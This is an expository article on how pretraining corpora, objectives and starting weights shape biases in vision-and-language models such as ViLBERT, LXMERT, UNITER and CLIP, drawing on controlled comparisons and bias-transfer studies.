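# How Pretraining Data and Objectives Bias Vision-Language Models

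## How image-text models are pretrained and what a transferred bias is

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes both images and text as input and produces an output that can depend on both, such as an answer to a question about a photograph, a caption, or a score for how well a sentence fits a picture. Developers usually train one in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns from a large collection of images with accompanying text, mostly captions, by solving exercises that need no extra labelling, such as filling in a missing word. During fine-tuning, it trains on a smaller dataset built for one task. What it learned in pretraining can persist through fine-tuning, including unintended biases, which often affect how it handles one type of input more than the other.

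Much of the evidence comes from one family of models, the vision-and-language BERTs of 2019 to 2021. They extend BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to read image regions alongside words. Newer systems have surpassed them, but the older models are small enough for researchers to change one part of pretraining, run it again and compare the results. Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, pretrained such models in five days each on a single graphics card.

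### From a captioned photograph to a fine-tuned model

Suppose a training pair consists of a photograph and the caption "A dog is asleep on a couch". An object detector processes the photograph first. Nearly all of these models use Faster R-CNN, already trained to recognise objects on Visual Genome, a dataset of images with crowdsourced labels. The detector proposes rectangular regions that probably contain an object and describes the appearance of each with a vector of 2,048 numbers. The model usually adds an encoding of the region's position and treats the result as a visual token, the counterpart of a word. *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) kept 36 regions per image, and *ViLBERT* (Lu, Batra and colleagues, 2019) kept between 10 and 36.

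These regions can overlap. The rectangle around the dog includes much of the couch, and *Oscar* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2020) points out that such overlap makes the two regions' vectors hard to tell apart, whereas the words "dog" and "couch" are distinct from the start.

A tokeniser splits the caption into tokens, which are words or word fragments. The model represents each token as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token itself and one for its position. It also adds a special classification token to the sequence, and that token's output vector later serves as a summary of the image-caption pair.

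Words and regions then enter a transformer, a stack of layers in which each token's vector takes in a weighted average of the vectors of other tokens. The weights, known as attention, come from dot products between a "query" vector belonging to the receiving token and a "key" vector belonging to each token it draws on. With $L$ for language and $V$ for vision, the scores for a whole image-text pair form a matrix of four blocks:

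$$S = \begin{pmatrix} S_{LL} & S_{LV} \\ S_{VL} & S_{VV} \end{pmatrix}$$

$S_{LV}$ holds the scores for words attending to regions, and $S_{VL}$ holds the scores for regions attending to words. A single-stream model puts both sequences into one transformer and computes all four blocks at once. A dual-stream model gives each modality its own transformer layers, which use only $S_{LL}$ or $S_{VV}$, and connects the streams through cross-attention layers, which use only $S_{LV}$ and $S_{VL}$. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) derives the dual-stream design as a restricted case of the single-stream one. In its controlled reruns, the choice between the two designs explained little of the difference in performance.

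Most of these transformers start from pretrained parameters rather than random ones. *VisualBERT* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019), for instance, starts from the parameters of BERT, which had learned to predict missing words in text from books and English Wikipedia. Before training on images, such a network can already complete an English sentence but has never processed a region vector.

After pretraining, developers train the model on a specific task. The most common is VQA 2.0, which consists of 1.1 million questions about photographs, each with ten human answers. Developers treat it as a choice among the 3,129 most frequent answers. They add an output layer that maps the summary of the question and image to a score for each answer, then train the whole transformer on the questions at a low learning rate. Tan and Bansal needed only four passes through the data and kept the detector frozen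 throughout.

So a fine-tuned model of this kind has gone through several rounds of pretraining. BERT learned from text, the detector from labelled objects, and the joint network from image-text pairs. Attributing a bias to pretraining is therefore incomplete without specifying which round it came from.

### Masked words, masked regions and matching

In masked language modelling (MLM), the training procedure hides about 15% of the words at random, and the network predicts them from everything else. Let $w$ stand for the words, $v$ for the image regions, $m$ for the hidden positions, $w_{\setminus m}$ for the words still visible and $\theta$ for the network's parameters. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

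$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = -\sum_{i \in m} \log_2 P_\theta(w_i \mid w_{\setminus m}, v)$$

If the hidden word is "dog" and the network gives it a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit; at one sixteenth, it is 4 bits. The remaining text narrows the options to a dog, a cat, a child and so on, and the image shows which one is right. If the hidden word is "on", the sentence alone is enough to predict it. MLM therefore rewards use of the image only for words that the rest of the sentence leaves uncertain. Tan and Bansal make the same point with the hidden word "carrot".

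Masked region modelling (MRM) turns the exercise around. Zeros replace the vector of the dog's region, and the network must recover something about it from the other regions and the caption. A hidden word has one right answer in a fixed vocabulary, but a hidden region is a point in a continuous space, so designers had to decide what an answer would be. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *UNITER*, tried the original feature vector, the detector's single most likely object class, and the detector's whole probability distribution over classes. This last form is MRC-KL:

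$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRC-KL}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_g(v_i)\,\|\,P_\theta(v_i \mid w, v_{\setminus m})\big) = \sum_{c} P_g(c)\,\log_2\frac{P_g(c)}{P_\theta(c)}$$

Here $P_g$ is the detector's distribution over object classes $c$ (usually 1,601 of them), and $P_\theta$ is the network's prediction. The loss is zero only when the network reproduces the detector's distribution exactly. For example, the detector might look at a curled-up dog and assign 0.6 to dog, 0.3 to cat and 0.1 to bear. A network that takes "dog" from the caption and assigns 0.98 to dog and 0.01 to each of the others has a loss of about 1.4 bits, even though its prediction is correct. The caption helps reduce the loss only to the extent that it agrees with the detector's output.

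Lu and colleagues, who used the same loss in ViLBERT, preferred predicting classes to predicting raw features because language usually identifies only the high-level content of an image and is unlikely to allow an exact reconstruction. They also thought a regression loss would be hard to balance against the loss on words.

Image-text matching (ITM) covers the pair as a whole. The network outputs a score $s_\theta(w,v)$ between 0 and 1, and the label $y$ is 1 for a true pair and 0 for a false one:

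$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ITM}} = -\big[\,y \log_2 s_\theta(w,v) + (1-y)\log_2\big(1-s_\theta(w,v)\big)\big]$$

If the dog photograph and its own caption receive a score of 0.9, the loss is 0.15 bits. If the caption comes from another image, such as "Two men repair a bicycle", the same score gives a loss of 3.3 bits. False pairs normally come from random swaps like this one, which makes them easy to spot. The network can reject this pair by recognising that the photograph contains no bicycle, and it seldom has to work out who is doing what to whom.

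The models train on a weighted sum of such losses or alternate between them. Chen and colleagues masked only one modality at a time, so that the word "dog" and the image region showing the dog were never masked together. Their total score across several benchmarks was 399.97 with this rule and 396.51 without it.

### Five recipes

The original papers combined these parts quite differently. COCO in the table is a set of everyday photographs with five crowdsourced captions each, while Conceptual Captions and SBU Captions are larger sets of images and captions from the web.

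| Model and paper | Pretraining corpus | Objectives | Streams | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT, by Li and colleagues | COCO: about 100,000 images, five captions each | MLM; matching of captions to the image | Single | BERT |
| UNITER, by Chen and colleagues | COCO, Visual Genome, Conceptual Captions, SBU Captions: about 9.6 million pairs on 4.2 million images | MLM; ITM; region-feature regression; MRC-KL; word-region alignment | Single | BERT |
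| Oscar, by Li and colleagues | COCO, Conceptual Captions, SBU Captions, Flickr30k and three question sets: 6.5 million texts on 4.1 million images | Masked words and object tags; detection of swapped tags | Single | BERT |
| LXMERT, by Tan and Bansal | COCO, Visual Genome and three question sets: 9.18 million texts on 180,000 images | MLM; region-feature regression; detected-class prediction; ITM; question answering | Dual | Random |
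| ViLBERT, by Lu and colleagues | Conceptual Captions: about 3.1 million pairs | MLM; MRC-KL; ITM | Dual | BERT for the text stream |

VisualBERT and Oscar, as first published, have no region-prediction loss, and VisualBERT's training never hides an image region. UNITER combines two region losses with an alignment loss that moves the vectors of words and matching regions closer together.

Oscar is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Its detector also supplies object tags, here "dog" and "couch", which enter the transformer as words. When training hides the tag "dog", the network has to name something in the image, which is a kind of prediction about image content in BERT's vocabulary, but it can do so from the caption. Oscar's other loss replaces the tags half the time with those of a different image and trains the network to detect the swap. Since the region vectors stay in place,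 the network could succeed by comparing the tags with the caption, both of which are text.

The corpora also overlap with fine-tuning data. About a third of LXMERT's texts and 30% of Oscar's are questions, including training questions from VQA 2.0. Both models are later fine-tuned on VQA 2.0, so they are exposed to any regularity in those questions during both stages.

### Contrastive training in CLIP

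OpenAI's CLIP drops the detector, the masking and the shared transformer. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder from random weights on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each encoder turns its input into a single vector. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the model computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, and training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs while lowering that of the $N^2-N$ false ones. The loss averages two cross-entropies, one for choosing the right text for each image and one for choosing the right image for each text. With $N = 32{,}768$, a batch contains about a billion possible pairings. The loss treats images and texts symmetrically, but Radford and colleagues selected the images through their text, by searching for pairs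 whose text contained one of 500,000 queries.

### Where text and images get unequal treatment

A pretraining recipe can be asymmetric in its starting weights, amounts of data, quality of targets or losses. A single model may combine all of these, so comparing two finished models rarely identifies what caused their differences.

Starting from BERT's weights gives the text side a head start. Tan and Bansal suspected that this does harm, since a network that already predicts words well from other words gains less from learning how they relate to the image. LXMERT had a lower pretraining loss with BERT weights for the first three epochs, but then the version with random weights caught up. On NLVR2, which tests whether a sentence is true of two photographs, LXMERT reached 74.9% accuracy from random weights and 70.1% from BERT weights. VisualBERT's ablation had the opposite result, with 66.7%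 from BERT weights and 64.7% from random ones. The size of the corpora may explain the conflict, since LXMERT could learn English from 9.18 million texts and VisualBERT from only about half a million. Both comparisons measure accuracy, which is only indirect evidence of how much either network used the image. The image side also has a head start, because the detector is already fully trained. Tan and Bansal gave their language encoder nine layers and their image encoder five to compensate for the detector's depth.

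An image-text corpus can contain much more text than image data, which a count of pairs doesn't show. LXMERT's corpus has about 51 texts per image, and about 100 million words compared with 6.5 million detected objects. More than half of UNITER's pairs come from Visual Genome, which has about 50 short descriptions per image. Conceptual Captions has one caption per image, so a model trained on it alone gets as many different images as texts, not counting the books and encyclopaedia articles used to train BERT.

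The targets differ in quality because a person wrote the hidden word, while a detector guessed the label of the hidden region. Machine-generated labels are called silver labels, and human annotations are called gold labels. Tan and Bansal acknowledged that their silver labels were noisy, but used them because the human annotations in their datasets followed inconsistent lists of classes. Chen and colleagues used the detector's full distribution over classes because its top guess may be wrong. Frank and colleagues later found the labels much noisier than they had expected. They suspect that their models ignored the caption when predicting regions because it didn't help them predict noise.

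A model has no direct incentive to learn a skill without a loss that rewards it, and even with one it may not learn the skill. In Chen and colleagues' ablation, pretraining on masked words alone gave a summed benchmark score of 386.10, and matching alone gave 385.29. Region-feature regression alone gave 344.66, slightly below the 346.24 of a model that started from BERT and had no image-text pretraining. Adding the region losses to masked words and matching raised the total from 393.04 to 399.97. Tan and Bansal found a far larger effect. Without its region tasks, LXMERT fell to 50.9% on NLVR2, which is about chance. Yet VisualBERT scored 67% on the same test with no region task. The two models differ in weights, streams and corpus, so we can't tell from their papers which difference matters.

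### Two kinds of bias

One kind of bias is cross-modal asymmetry, in which a model relies on one modality more than the other. Frank and colleagues distinguished vision-for-language, the use of the image to predict words, from language-for-vision, the use of text to predict image content, and found much more vision-for-language in the models they tested. Asymmetric pretraining is a possible cause of this uneven reliance, but pretraining that treats both modalities the same way might also produce it, because a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows.

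The other kind is a learned association about content or social groups, such as a link between men and skateboards. In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) looked for such links before and after fine-tuning. To measure intrinsic bias, which appears in the pretrained model's own predictions, they hid the gendered words in captions like "A woman walking her dog", supplied the image, and recorded which gender the model predicted alongside which objects. To measure extrinsic bias, which appears in behaviour on a downstream task, they compared the fine-tuned model's performance on images of men, of women and of people whose captions name no gender.

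Intrinsic metrics originally measured the geometry of word vectors. According to *Bias in Language Models* (2024), some researchers later drew the line between intrinsic and extrinsic metrics at fine-tuning, so even a question-answering benchmark counts as intrinsic if they run it beforehand. This distinction works for a vision-and-language BERT, which can do little before fine-tuning, but it fits current models poorly because people often use them with only a prompt.

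### What counts as transfer

Finding a bias in a fine-tuned model does not show that it came from pretraining. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022), a study of image classifiers, attributes a bias to pretraining when it appears in both the pretrained and fine-tuned models but not in a model trained from scratch on the target data alone. For example, ImageNet, a standard pretraining dataset, has a class for chain-link fences, and models pretrained on it react to a chain-like pattern laid over any picture. CIFAR-10, a small dataset of animals and vehicles, has no such class. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 does not react to the pattern, but one pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 does.

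A linear classifier shows how this can happen. For an example $x_i$ with label $y_i$, weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the logistic function $\sigma$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla \ell_{\mathbf{w}}(x_i, y_i) = \big(\sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top x_i) - y_i\big)\,x_i$$

Every update is thus a multiple of some training example. If the target dataset has fewer examples than the input has dimensions, some directions are orthogonal to every example. Fine-tuning does not change the weights along those directions, so any pretraining bias there remains.

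Fine-tuning can correct a pretrained bias when its examples trigger that bias. Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog images in the pretraining data, then spread the same square evenly over all classes of the target data. Fine-tuning the whole network removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, likewise found that fine-tuned models can inherit bias and that fairly minor changes to the fine-tuning data can correct it, often with a negligible loss of performance. These results suggest that fine-tuning a vision-and-language BERT can correct biases in the transformer, which is updated, but not those in a frozen detector.

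Testing whether a bias transfers through fine-tuning requires measuring the same thing before and after. According to *Bias after Prompting* (2025), earlier research on text models had mostly found no significant bias transfer through fine-tuning, and some of those researchers attributed this to incompatible intrinsic and extrinsic metrics. Using a unified metric, the paper found that biases of pretrained language models can carry over to downstream tasks.

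The same standard applies to reliance on one modality, where the fine-tuning data are an obvious alternative explanation. Tan and Bansal report that a model given only the question, without the image, correctly answers 44.3% of VQA 2.0 questions overall and 66.8% of the yes-or-no questions. A model can learn to rely on language priors, which are answers that the text alone makes likely whatever the image shows, from the VQA data without pretraining. Attributing this reliance to pretraining requires finding it in the pretrained model and showing that it is weaker or missing in a control that learned from the same questions without that pretraining.

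For some tasks, a model trained from scratch is not a useful control. On VQA 2.0, LXMERT's architecture reaches 65.1% when trained from scratch and 69.9% with pretraining, which is close enough for a comparison. On NLVR2, the model trained from scratch scores 50.9%. It has learned next to nothing about the task, so finding no bias in it would prove little. The workable alternative is to pretrain the same architecture more than once, changing only the corpus, the starting weights or a loss, and to fine-tune every version on identical data. If the bias changes by more than it varies between random seeds, pretraining is responsible for at least that much of it.

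## Controlled comparisons of architectures and pretraining corpora

*Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* compares five vision-and-language BERTs under identical conditions, unlike the papers that introduced them. It also measures how much the models' scores vary when only the random seed changes.

The comparison uses VOLTA, a software framework that builds all five models from one kind of transformer layer. The layer can switch off any of its four blocks of attention scores by setting the scores in that block to minus infinity, which gives the block zero attention weight. The same layer can therefore work in both single-stream and dual-stream models without changes to the surrounding code.

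### Five models on one corpus

The researchers first used the official code to retrain ViLBERT, LXMERT and VL-BERT on the same 2.77 million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, after removing images that appear in the test sets of common tasks. VL-BERT is a single-stream model that adds a vector for the whole image to every word. The gaps between the models narrowed after retraining. LXMERT had looked clearly best at answering questions, probably because its original corpus contained many questions and one of its losses rewarded answering them.

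Next, they trained all five models for ten epochs each with the same hyperparameters, image regions, BERT starting weights and three losses (MLM, MRC-KL and ITM). In the results below, RefCOCO+ tests whether a model can pick out the region that a phrase refers to. The Flickr30k columns give the percentage of searches in which the correct photograph or caption ranks first.

| Model | Streams | VQA 2.0 | RefCOCO+ | NLVR2 | Flickr30k, finding images | Flickr30k, finding captions |
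|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | Dual | 68.7 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 59.8 | 76.7 |
| LXMERT | Dual | 67.1 | 68.8 | 69.1 | 50.4 | 62.5 |
| VL-BERT | Single | 68.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 57.9 | 68.5 |
| VisualBERT | Single | 68.2 | 69.7 | 71.3 | 61.1 | 75.5 |
| UNITER | Single | 68.8 | 71.9 | 72.9 | 60.9 | 74.2 |

The models other than LXMERT are within 0.6 points of each other on VQA 2.0 and within 1.6 points on NLVR2. In the original papers, LXMERT led VisualBERT on NLVR2 by about 75% to 67%. Here VisualBERT is ahead, so its single-stream design can't have caused the original deficit. VisualBERT is now pretrained on far more images and with a region loss it lacked before. Since both changed together, we can't tell from this comparison which one helped.

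LXMERT's row understates its performance because it reports the first pretraining run. When the researchers repeated pretraining with other seeds, that run proved the worst of ten, with a caption-retrieval score 10 points below the average. They suspect that LXMERT needs more than ten epochs, since its developers had trained it for twenty.

### How much the seed matters

To measure variation from pretraining, the researchers pretrained every model ten times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy once on four tasks. The seed determines the order of the data and the initial values of any layer that does not come from BERT. To measure variation from fine-tuning, they fine-tuned one pretrained copy of each model ten times on RefCOCO+ and on NLVR2.

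Fine-tuning scores had an average standard deviation of 0.3 points, but a model's best and worst runs often differed by a point or more. Changing the pretraining seed could also move scores by more than a point on several tasks. A one-point difference between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that one recipe is better. The experiments took 1,500 GPU-days in total, and few studies of pretraining corpora repeat their runs this often.

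The researchers used ten runs per model to test whether the number of streams matters. Of five comparisons between single-stream and dual-stream models, only the one on Flickr30k caption retrieval showed a statistically significant difference. They excluded LXMERT because it converged slowly, which left ViLBERT as the only dual-stream model. Differences between individual models were significant on every task.

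Some of those differences come from the embedding layer, which turns words and image regions into the vectors that enter the transformer. In this setup, VL-BERT, VisualBERT and UNITER differ only in this layer. VisualBERT's embedding layer omits the position of each region, and the model scores 2.2 points below UNITER on RefCOCO+, where the answer is a region. Swapping the embedding layers of ViLBERT and UNITER affected retrieval and RefCOCO+ most, but neither layer was better in both models.

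The researchers then tested the models on a contrast set for NLVR2, made up of test examples with small edits that change the correct answer. LXMERT's score fell by about 15 points, and the models that had beaten it on the ordinary test now scored about the same as it did. This means much of their lead had come from regularities in the ordinary test that the edits broke. The models may have learned these regularities from NLVR2's training examples, which all five saw during fine-tuning. Because the experiment used only one pretraining corpus, it can't separate that explanation from an effect of pretraining.

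### Matching the corpus to the task

In *Are we pretraining it right?*, Singh, Goswami and Parikh (2020) pretrained VisualBERT and ViLBERT separately on COCO captions, the questions and answers of VQA 2.0, and a subset of Conceptual Captions cut to the size of COCO. VQA 2.0 uses the same photographs as COCO with different text. Conceptual Captions also consists of captioned images, but the images differ from COCO's. An object detector found about 44 objects per image in COCO and 32 in Conceptual Captions.

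The downstream tasks resemble these corpora to different degrees. VizWiz consists of questions about images, like VQA 2.0, but blind people took its photographs to get help with daily tasks, and 54% of its questions are unanswerable. In SNLI-VE, the model judges whether a statement is true, false or undetermined given a photograph from Flickr, which is also the source of COCO's images. In MM-IMDB, which resembles none of the three corpora, the model predicts a film's genres from its poster and plot outline. The MM-IMDB score below is micro F1, which combines the share of predicted genres that are correct with the share of correct genres that the model predicts.

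| Model | Image-text pretraining | VQA 2.0 | VizWiz | SNLI-VE | MM-IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | None | 68.28 | 52.45 | 75.93 | 68.14 |
| VisualBERT | COCO | 69.90 | 53.19 | 77.57 | 66.47 |
| VisualBERT | VQA 2.0 | 69.34 | 53.44 | 77.20 | 66.50 |
| VisualBERT | Conceptual Captions subset | 68.58 | 52.59 | 77.44 | 67.04 |
| ViLBERT | None | 68.15 | 51.59 | 75.16 | 66.77 |
| ViLBERT | COCO | 69.01 | 52.84 | 75.78 | 66.42 |
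| ViLBERT | VQA 2.0 | 69.05 | 52.77 | 75.39 | 65.63 |
| ViLBERT | Conceptual Captions subset | 68.42 | 52.04 | 69.40 | 66.70 |

On VQA 2.0 and VizWiz, both models gained least from Conceptual Captions. Most gaps between corpora are about a point or less, similar to the differences between seeds in VOLTA, and the table doesn't report variation across runs. The agreement between the two models on both tasks is therefore better evidence than any single gap. Singh and colleagues also found that COCO remained the better corpus for VQA 2.0 when they used all 3.1 million available Conceptual Captions pairs.

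The most striking result is the drop in ViLBERT's SNLI-VE score, from 75.16 without image-text pretraining to 69.40 after pretraining on the Conceptual Captions subset. It is also the least consistent with the other results, since VisualBERT improved on SNLI-VE after pretraining on the same subset, and ViLBERT reached 75.67 with the full Conceptual Captions. If the captions had made ViLBERT worse at judging statements, training on ten times as many would probably not have restored its score. An unstable training run is a more likely explanation, although only repeated runs could confirm it.

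The drops on MM-IMDB are smaller but more convincing. All six pretrained versions did worse than the same architecture without image-text pretraining, by 0.07 to 1.67 points of micro F1 and 0.28 to 2.23 points of macro F1, which gives every genre equal weight. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch in both images and text. The starting weights may matter too, because the versions without image-text pretraining still start from BERT, and plot outlines are closer to BERT's training text than to captions or short questions. Pretraining on captions may have overwritten some of what BERT had learned about longer text. Testing the models on the plot outlines alone, before and after image-text pretraining, would help check this.

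Fine-tuning also hides much of the difference between corpora. When Singh and colleagues froze VisualBERT and trained only a new output layer for VQA 2.0, the model scored 60.25 after pretraining on VQA 2.0 and 48.64 after pretraining on COCO. With full fine-tuning, the model pretrained on COCO scored half a point higher than the one pretrained on VQA 2.0. Similar scores after fine-tuning are therefore not evidence that a model learned the same things from two corpora.

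However, practice on the downstream task during pretraining explains the large gap with frozen models more simply than similarity of domain does. The VQA 2.0 pretraining text came from the same dataset as the downstream task and included an answer after each question, and masking sometimes hid that answer. On VizWiz, where the questions and photographs are new, VQA 2.0's lead over the next-best corpus was only 2 points.

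Singh and colleagues trained a captioning model on COCO, used it to write new captions for the images in Conceptual Captions, and pretrained ViLBERT and VisualBERT on the same images with the new text. Compared with the original captions, the generated ones raised ViLBERT's score on VQA 2.0 from 68.38 to 68.84 and VisualBERT's from 68.91 to 68.97. Both models did slightly worse on SNLI-VE. The COCO-style captions were thus about as useful as text from the web, but the differences are too small to establish that they were better.

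### Six corpora and one architecture

Fine-tuning is less of a problem in *Decoupling the Role of Data, Attention, and Losses in Multimodal Transformers* because Hendricks, Mellor and colleagues (2021) skip it in most of their tests. They pretrained a model similar to ViLBERT on six corpora and tested how well it could find the photograph that matches a caption. They call a test zero-shot when it involves no fine-tuning and uses a dataset that was not part of pretraining. The scores below are the percentage of searches in which the correct photograph comes first.

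Two of the corpora come from Localized Narratives, in which people described an image aloud while pointing at its parts. The last column of the table gives the average share of a caption's words that match the labels an object detector assigned to the image.

| Corpus | Images | Texts | Source of text | Word-object overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 83,000 | 592,000 | Written by annotators | 0.42 |
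| Visual Genome | 110,000 | 5.4 million | Annotators' descriptions of regions | 0.82 |
| COCO narratives | 83,000 | 230,000 | Spoken descriptions | 0.27 |
| Open Images narratives | 500,000 | 1.3 million | Spoken descriptions | 0.25 |
| SBU Captions | 1 million | 1 million | Flickr users' captions | 0.14 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2.7 million | 2.7 million | Alt-text from websites | 0.11 |

Larger corpora usually gave better results, but pretraining on COCO's 83,000 images consistently worked better than pretraining on SBU's one million. The clearest comparison is between COCO captions and COCO narratives, which describe the same photographs. The captions gave substantially better retrieval. Image content can't explain that difference, but the larger number of captions could.

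Hendricks and colleagues suspected that the wording mattered. They trained a small language model on the text of each corpus and measured its perplexity on the captions used for testing. For a text of $n$ words, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the language model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. COCO's text gave the lowest perplexity, followed by Visual Genome and the COCO narratives. The corpora ranked in the same order on retrieval performance, from best to worst. All three have similar numbers of images, so this suggests that a corpus works better when its language resembles that of the test.

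Perplexity doesn't explain why SBU led to worse retrieval than the Open Images narratives, since SBU's text gave lower perplexity. SBU also has twice as many images. Hendricks and colleagues proposed that SBU's captions are noisier, meaning they often don't describe the picture. For example, someone who uploads a holiday photograph may write about the holiday. The overlap scores of 0.14 for SBU and 0.25 for the narratives seem to support this explanation.

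Overlap does not explain the other corpora's results as well. Conceptual Captions has the lowest overlap, yet it and COCO were the two best corpora. Visual Genome has almost twice COCO's overlap and did worse. Conceptual Captions could have beaten SBU because it has 2.7 times as many images. But with only six corpora, size, wording or noise could explain almost any ranking.

Word-object overlap is also a poor measure of noise. For a picture of a dog asleep on a couch, the correct caption "a canine on a settee" scores zero if the detector's labels are "dog" and "couch", while the false caption "a dog bites a couch" scores well. The measure especially favours Visual Genome, because the detector learned its labels from that dataset and short descriptions of single regions contain few words besides object names. The noise explanation may still be right about SBU. A direct test would swap the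 captions of a known fraction of images within one corpus, pretrain again and measure how quickly performance falls.

The best pretraining corpus also depends on the test. Without fine-tuning, pretraining on COCO gave a Flickr30k score 3.8 points higher than pretraining on the Open Images narratives, but after fine-tuning the score was 2.9 points lower. Pretraining on Conceptual Captions gave better results than Visual Genome on fine-tuned retrieval and about equal results on VQA 2.0. Hendricks and colleagues think VQA 2.0 performance varies less with the pretraining corpus because the VQA 2.0 training set is large.

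Hendricks and colleagues also tested starting weights, on which LXMERT and VisualBERT had given opposite results. Their model, pretrained on Conceptual Captions, scored 41.9 on Flickr30k and 21.3 on COCO when it started from random weights, and 39.7 and 20.4 when it started from BERT's. This fits the idea that BERT's weights help only when the image-text corpus is too small for the model to learn English from. A version that had no region loss and replaced the pretrained detector with an image network trained from scratch scored higher on Flickr30k (43.4) but lower on COCO (20.6). For retrieval, at least, the model needed neither BERT's weights nor a pretrained detector.

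### Sampling from a mixed corpus

A pretraining corpus depends on both which datasets it includes and how often each one is sampled during training. Hendricks and colleagues combined the four datasets used for UNITER, including COCO, and compared sampling from the pooled examples with sampling equally from each dataset. On COCO retrieval, pooled sampling scored 26.4 and equal sampling scored 37.1. This difference is far larger than any between seeds in VOLTA, except perhaps LXMERT's.

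The image counts suggest that this is because the model trained with equal sampling was trained on COCO examples about twelve times as often before it was tested on COCO. COCO has 83,000 of the roughly 3.9 million images in the mixture, so it supplies about 2% of the examples if every image is equally likely to be drawn, compared with 25% when the datasets are sampled equally. Hendricks and colleagues removed the test photographs from the training data, but the remaining COCO photographs come from the same collection and their captions have the same style. They label this test zero-shot, although COCO is in the training mixture, which their own definition of zero-shot excludes.

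The 10.7-point gain is good evidence that corpus weighting matters, but weaker evidence that equal sampling generally produces a better model. It also means that two developers can use the same datasets and end up with quite different models.

### Corpus composition in recent models

Models of 2025 and 2026 learn from far more data, which might make the choice of corpus less important. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with contrastive models similar to CLIP. They built three English corpora of 5 billion image-text pairs each from the same web data. The first was a random sample, the second contained pairs selected with CLIP for a close match between image and text, and the third contained pairs selected with a classifier they had trained to recognise matching pairs.

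The comparison used three corpora of the same size, a random sample and two filtered sets, one of which was selected by CLIP. Models trained on the CLIP-selected corpus did best on tests such as ImageNet and COCO, whose content is mostly Western. On tests of cultural diversity, such as recognising household objects or landmarks from many parts of the world, models trained on either filtered corpus did worse than those trained on the random sample. The amount of data can't explain this difference. A filter that appears to remove only bad captions also changes which places and objects a model learns about.

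Adding data had similarly uneven effects. For one model, Wang and colleagues compared ten passes over 10 billion image-text pairs with a single pass over 100 billion, using the same amount of computation. After ten examples per class, accuracy at guessing where a household photograph came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7% with the larger corpus. Across the Western-centred tests, the larger corpus made no statistically significant difference.

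Models that generate text also depend on the corpus. For *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), the data-curation company DatologyAI joined a pretrained image encoder to language models of three sizes. At each size, it trained one model on about 10 million existing examples and another on a curated version of the same collection, keeping the architecture, training procedure and amount of computation the same. Curation raised average accuracy over 20 benchmarks and three seeds at every size, and the smallest model trained on curated data outperformed the largest trained on uncurated data. Accuracy rose from 48.9% to 61.9% at 1 billion parameters, from 53.8% to 65.5% at 2 billion and from 54.7% to 68.7% at 4 billion.

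DatologyAI, which sells this kind of data curation, tested a pipeline that removed duplicates, filtered examples, adjusted the mixture and added synthetic data, some of it for specific skills. At 2 billion parameters, scores rose by 15.4 points on the benchmarks that guided these choices and by 7.2 points on the other nine. The smaller gain is the better estimate of the general benefit, and it is still large compared with the variation between seeds. Because the pipeline made all these changes at once, the experiment doesn't show which of them was responsible for the gains.

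Adding other kinds of data can work better than pretraining only on data that matches the task. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan et al., 2026) trained models from scratch on text and images together, so that no earlier language model could influence the results. It compared 100 billion tokens of visual question answering with mixtures of 20 billion such tokens and 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned images. Every mixture gave better question-answering accuracy than the question-answering data alone. Singh and colleagues, though, had compared small corpora and found that a close match to the task helped. Once a model has seen enough examples of a task, it may learn more from other data than from further examples.

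Tong and colleagues also found that adding video without text left perplexity on ordinary web text about as good as training on text alone, while adding image-caption pairs made it slightly worse. Machine-written captions, which were the least similar to the web text by one measure, worsened perplexity more than captions from the web but improved question answering. Part of the apparent competition between vision and language may therefore come from the difference in style between captions and web text.

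Developers can study some of these effects without training a full-sized model each time. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fitted formulas to small models and used them to predict the loss of larger ones, including image encoders trained on mixtures of web alt-text, higher-quality captions and synthetic captions. These formulas predict loss, but models with similarly low loss can make very different kinds of errors.

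### Accuracy and the direction of errors

All these experiments show that a model's abilities depend on its corpus. Most of them measure accuracy, which counts errors but doesn't capture bias, used here to mean a tendency for errors to lean in a particular direction.

Consider a test of $N$ yes-or-no questions, half with the answer "yes". Let $F_y$ be the number of wrong "yes" answers and $F_n$ the number of wrong "no" answers. Then

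$$\text{error rate} = \frac{F_y + F_n}{N}, \qquad \text{lean towards "yes"} = \frac{F_y - F_n}{N}$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions. After pretraining on corpus A, it wrongly answers "yes" 150 times and "no" 150 times, so it is 70% accurate and has no bias towards either answer. With corpus B, it makes 100 errors of each kind, which raises its accuracy to 80%, still without bias. With corpus C, it wrongly answers "yes" 190 times and "no" 10 times. Its accuracy is again 80%, but it is now strongly biased towards "yes". Comparing B and C by accuracy alone would miss this bias.

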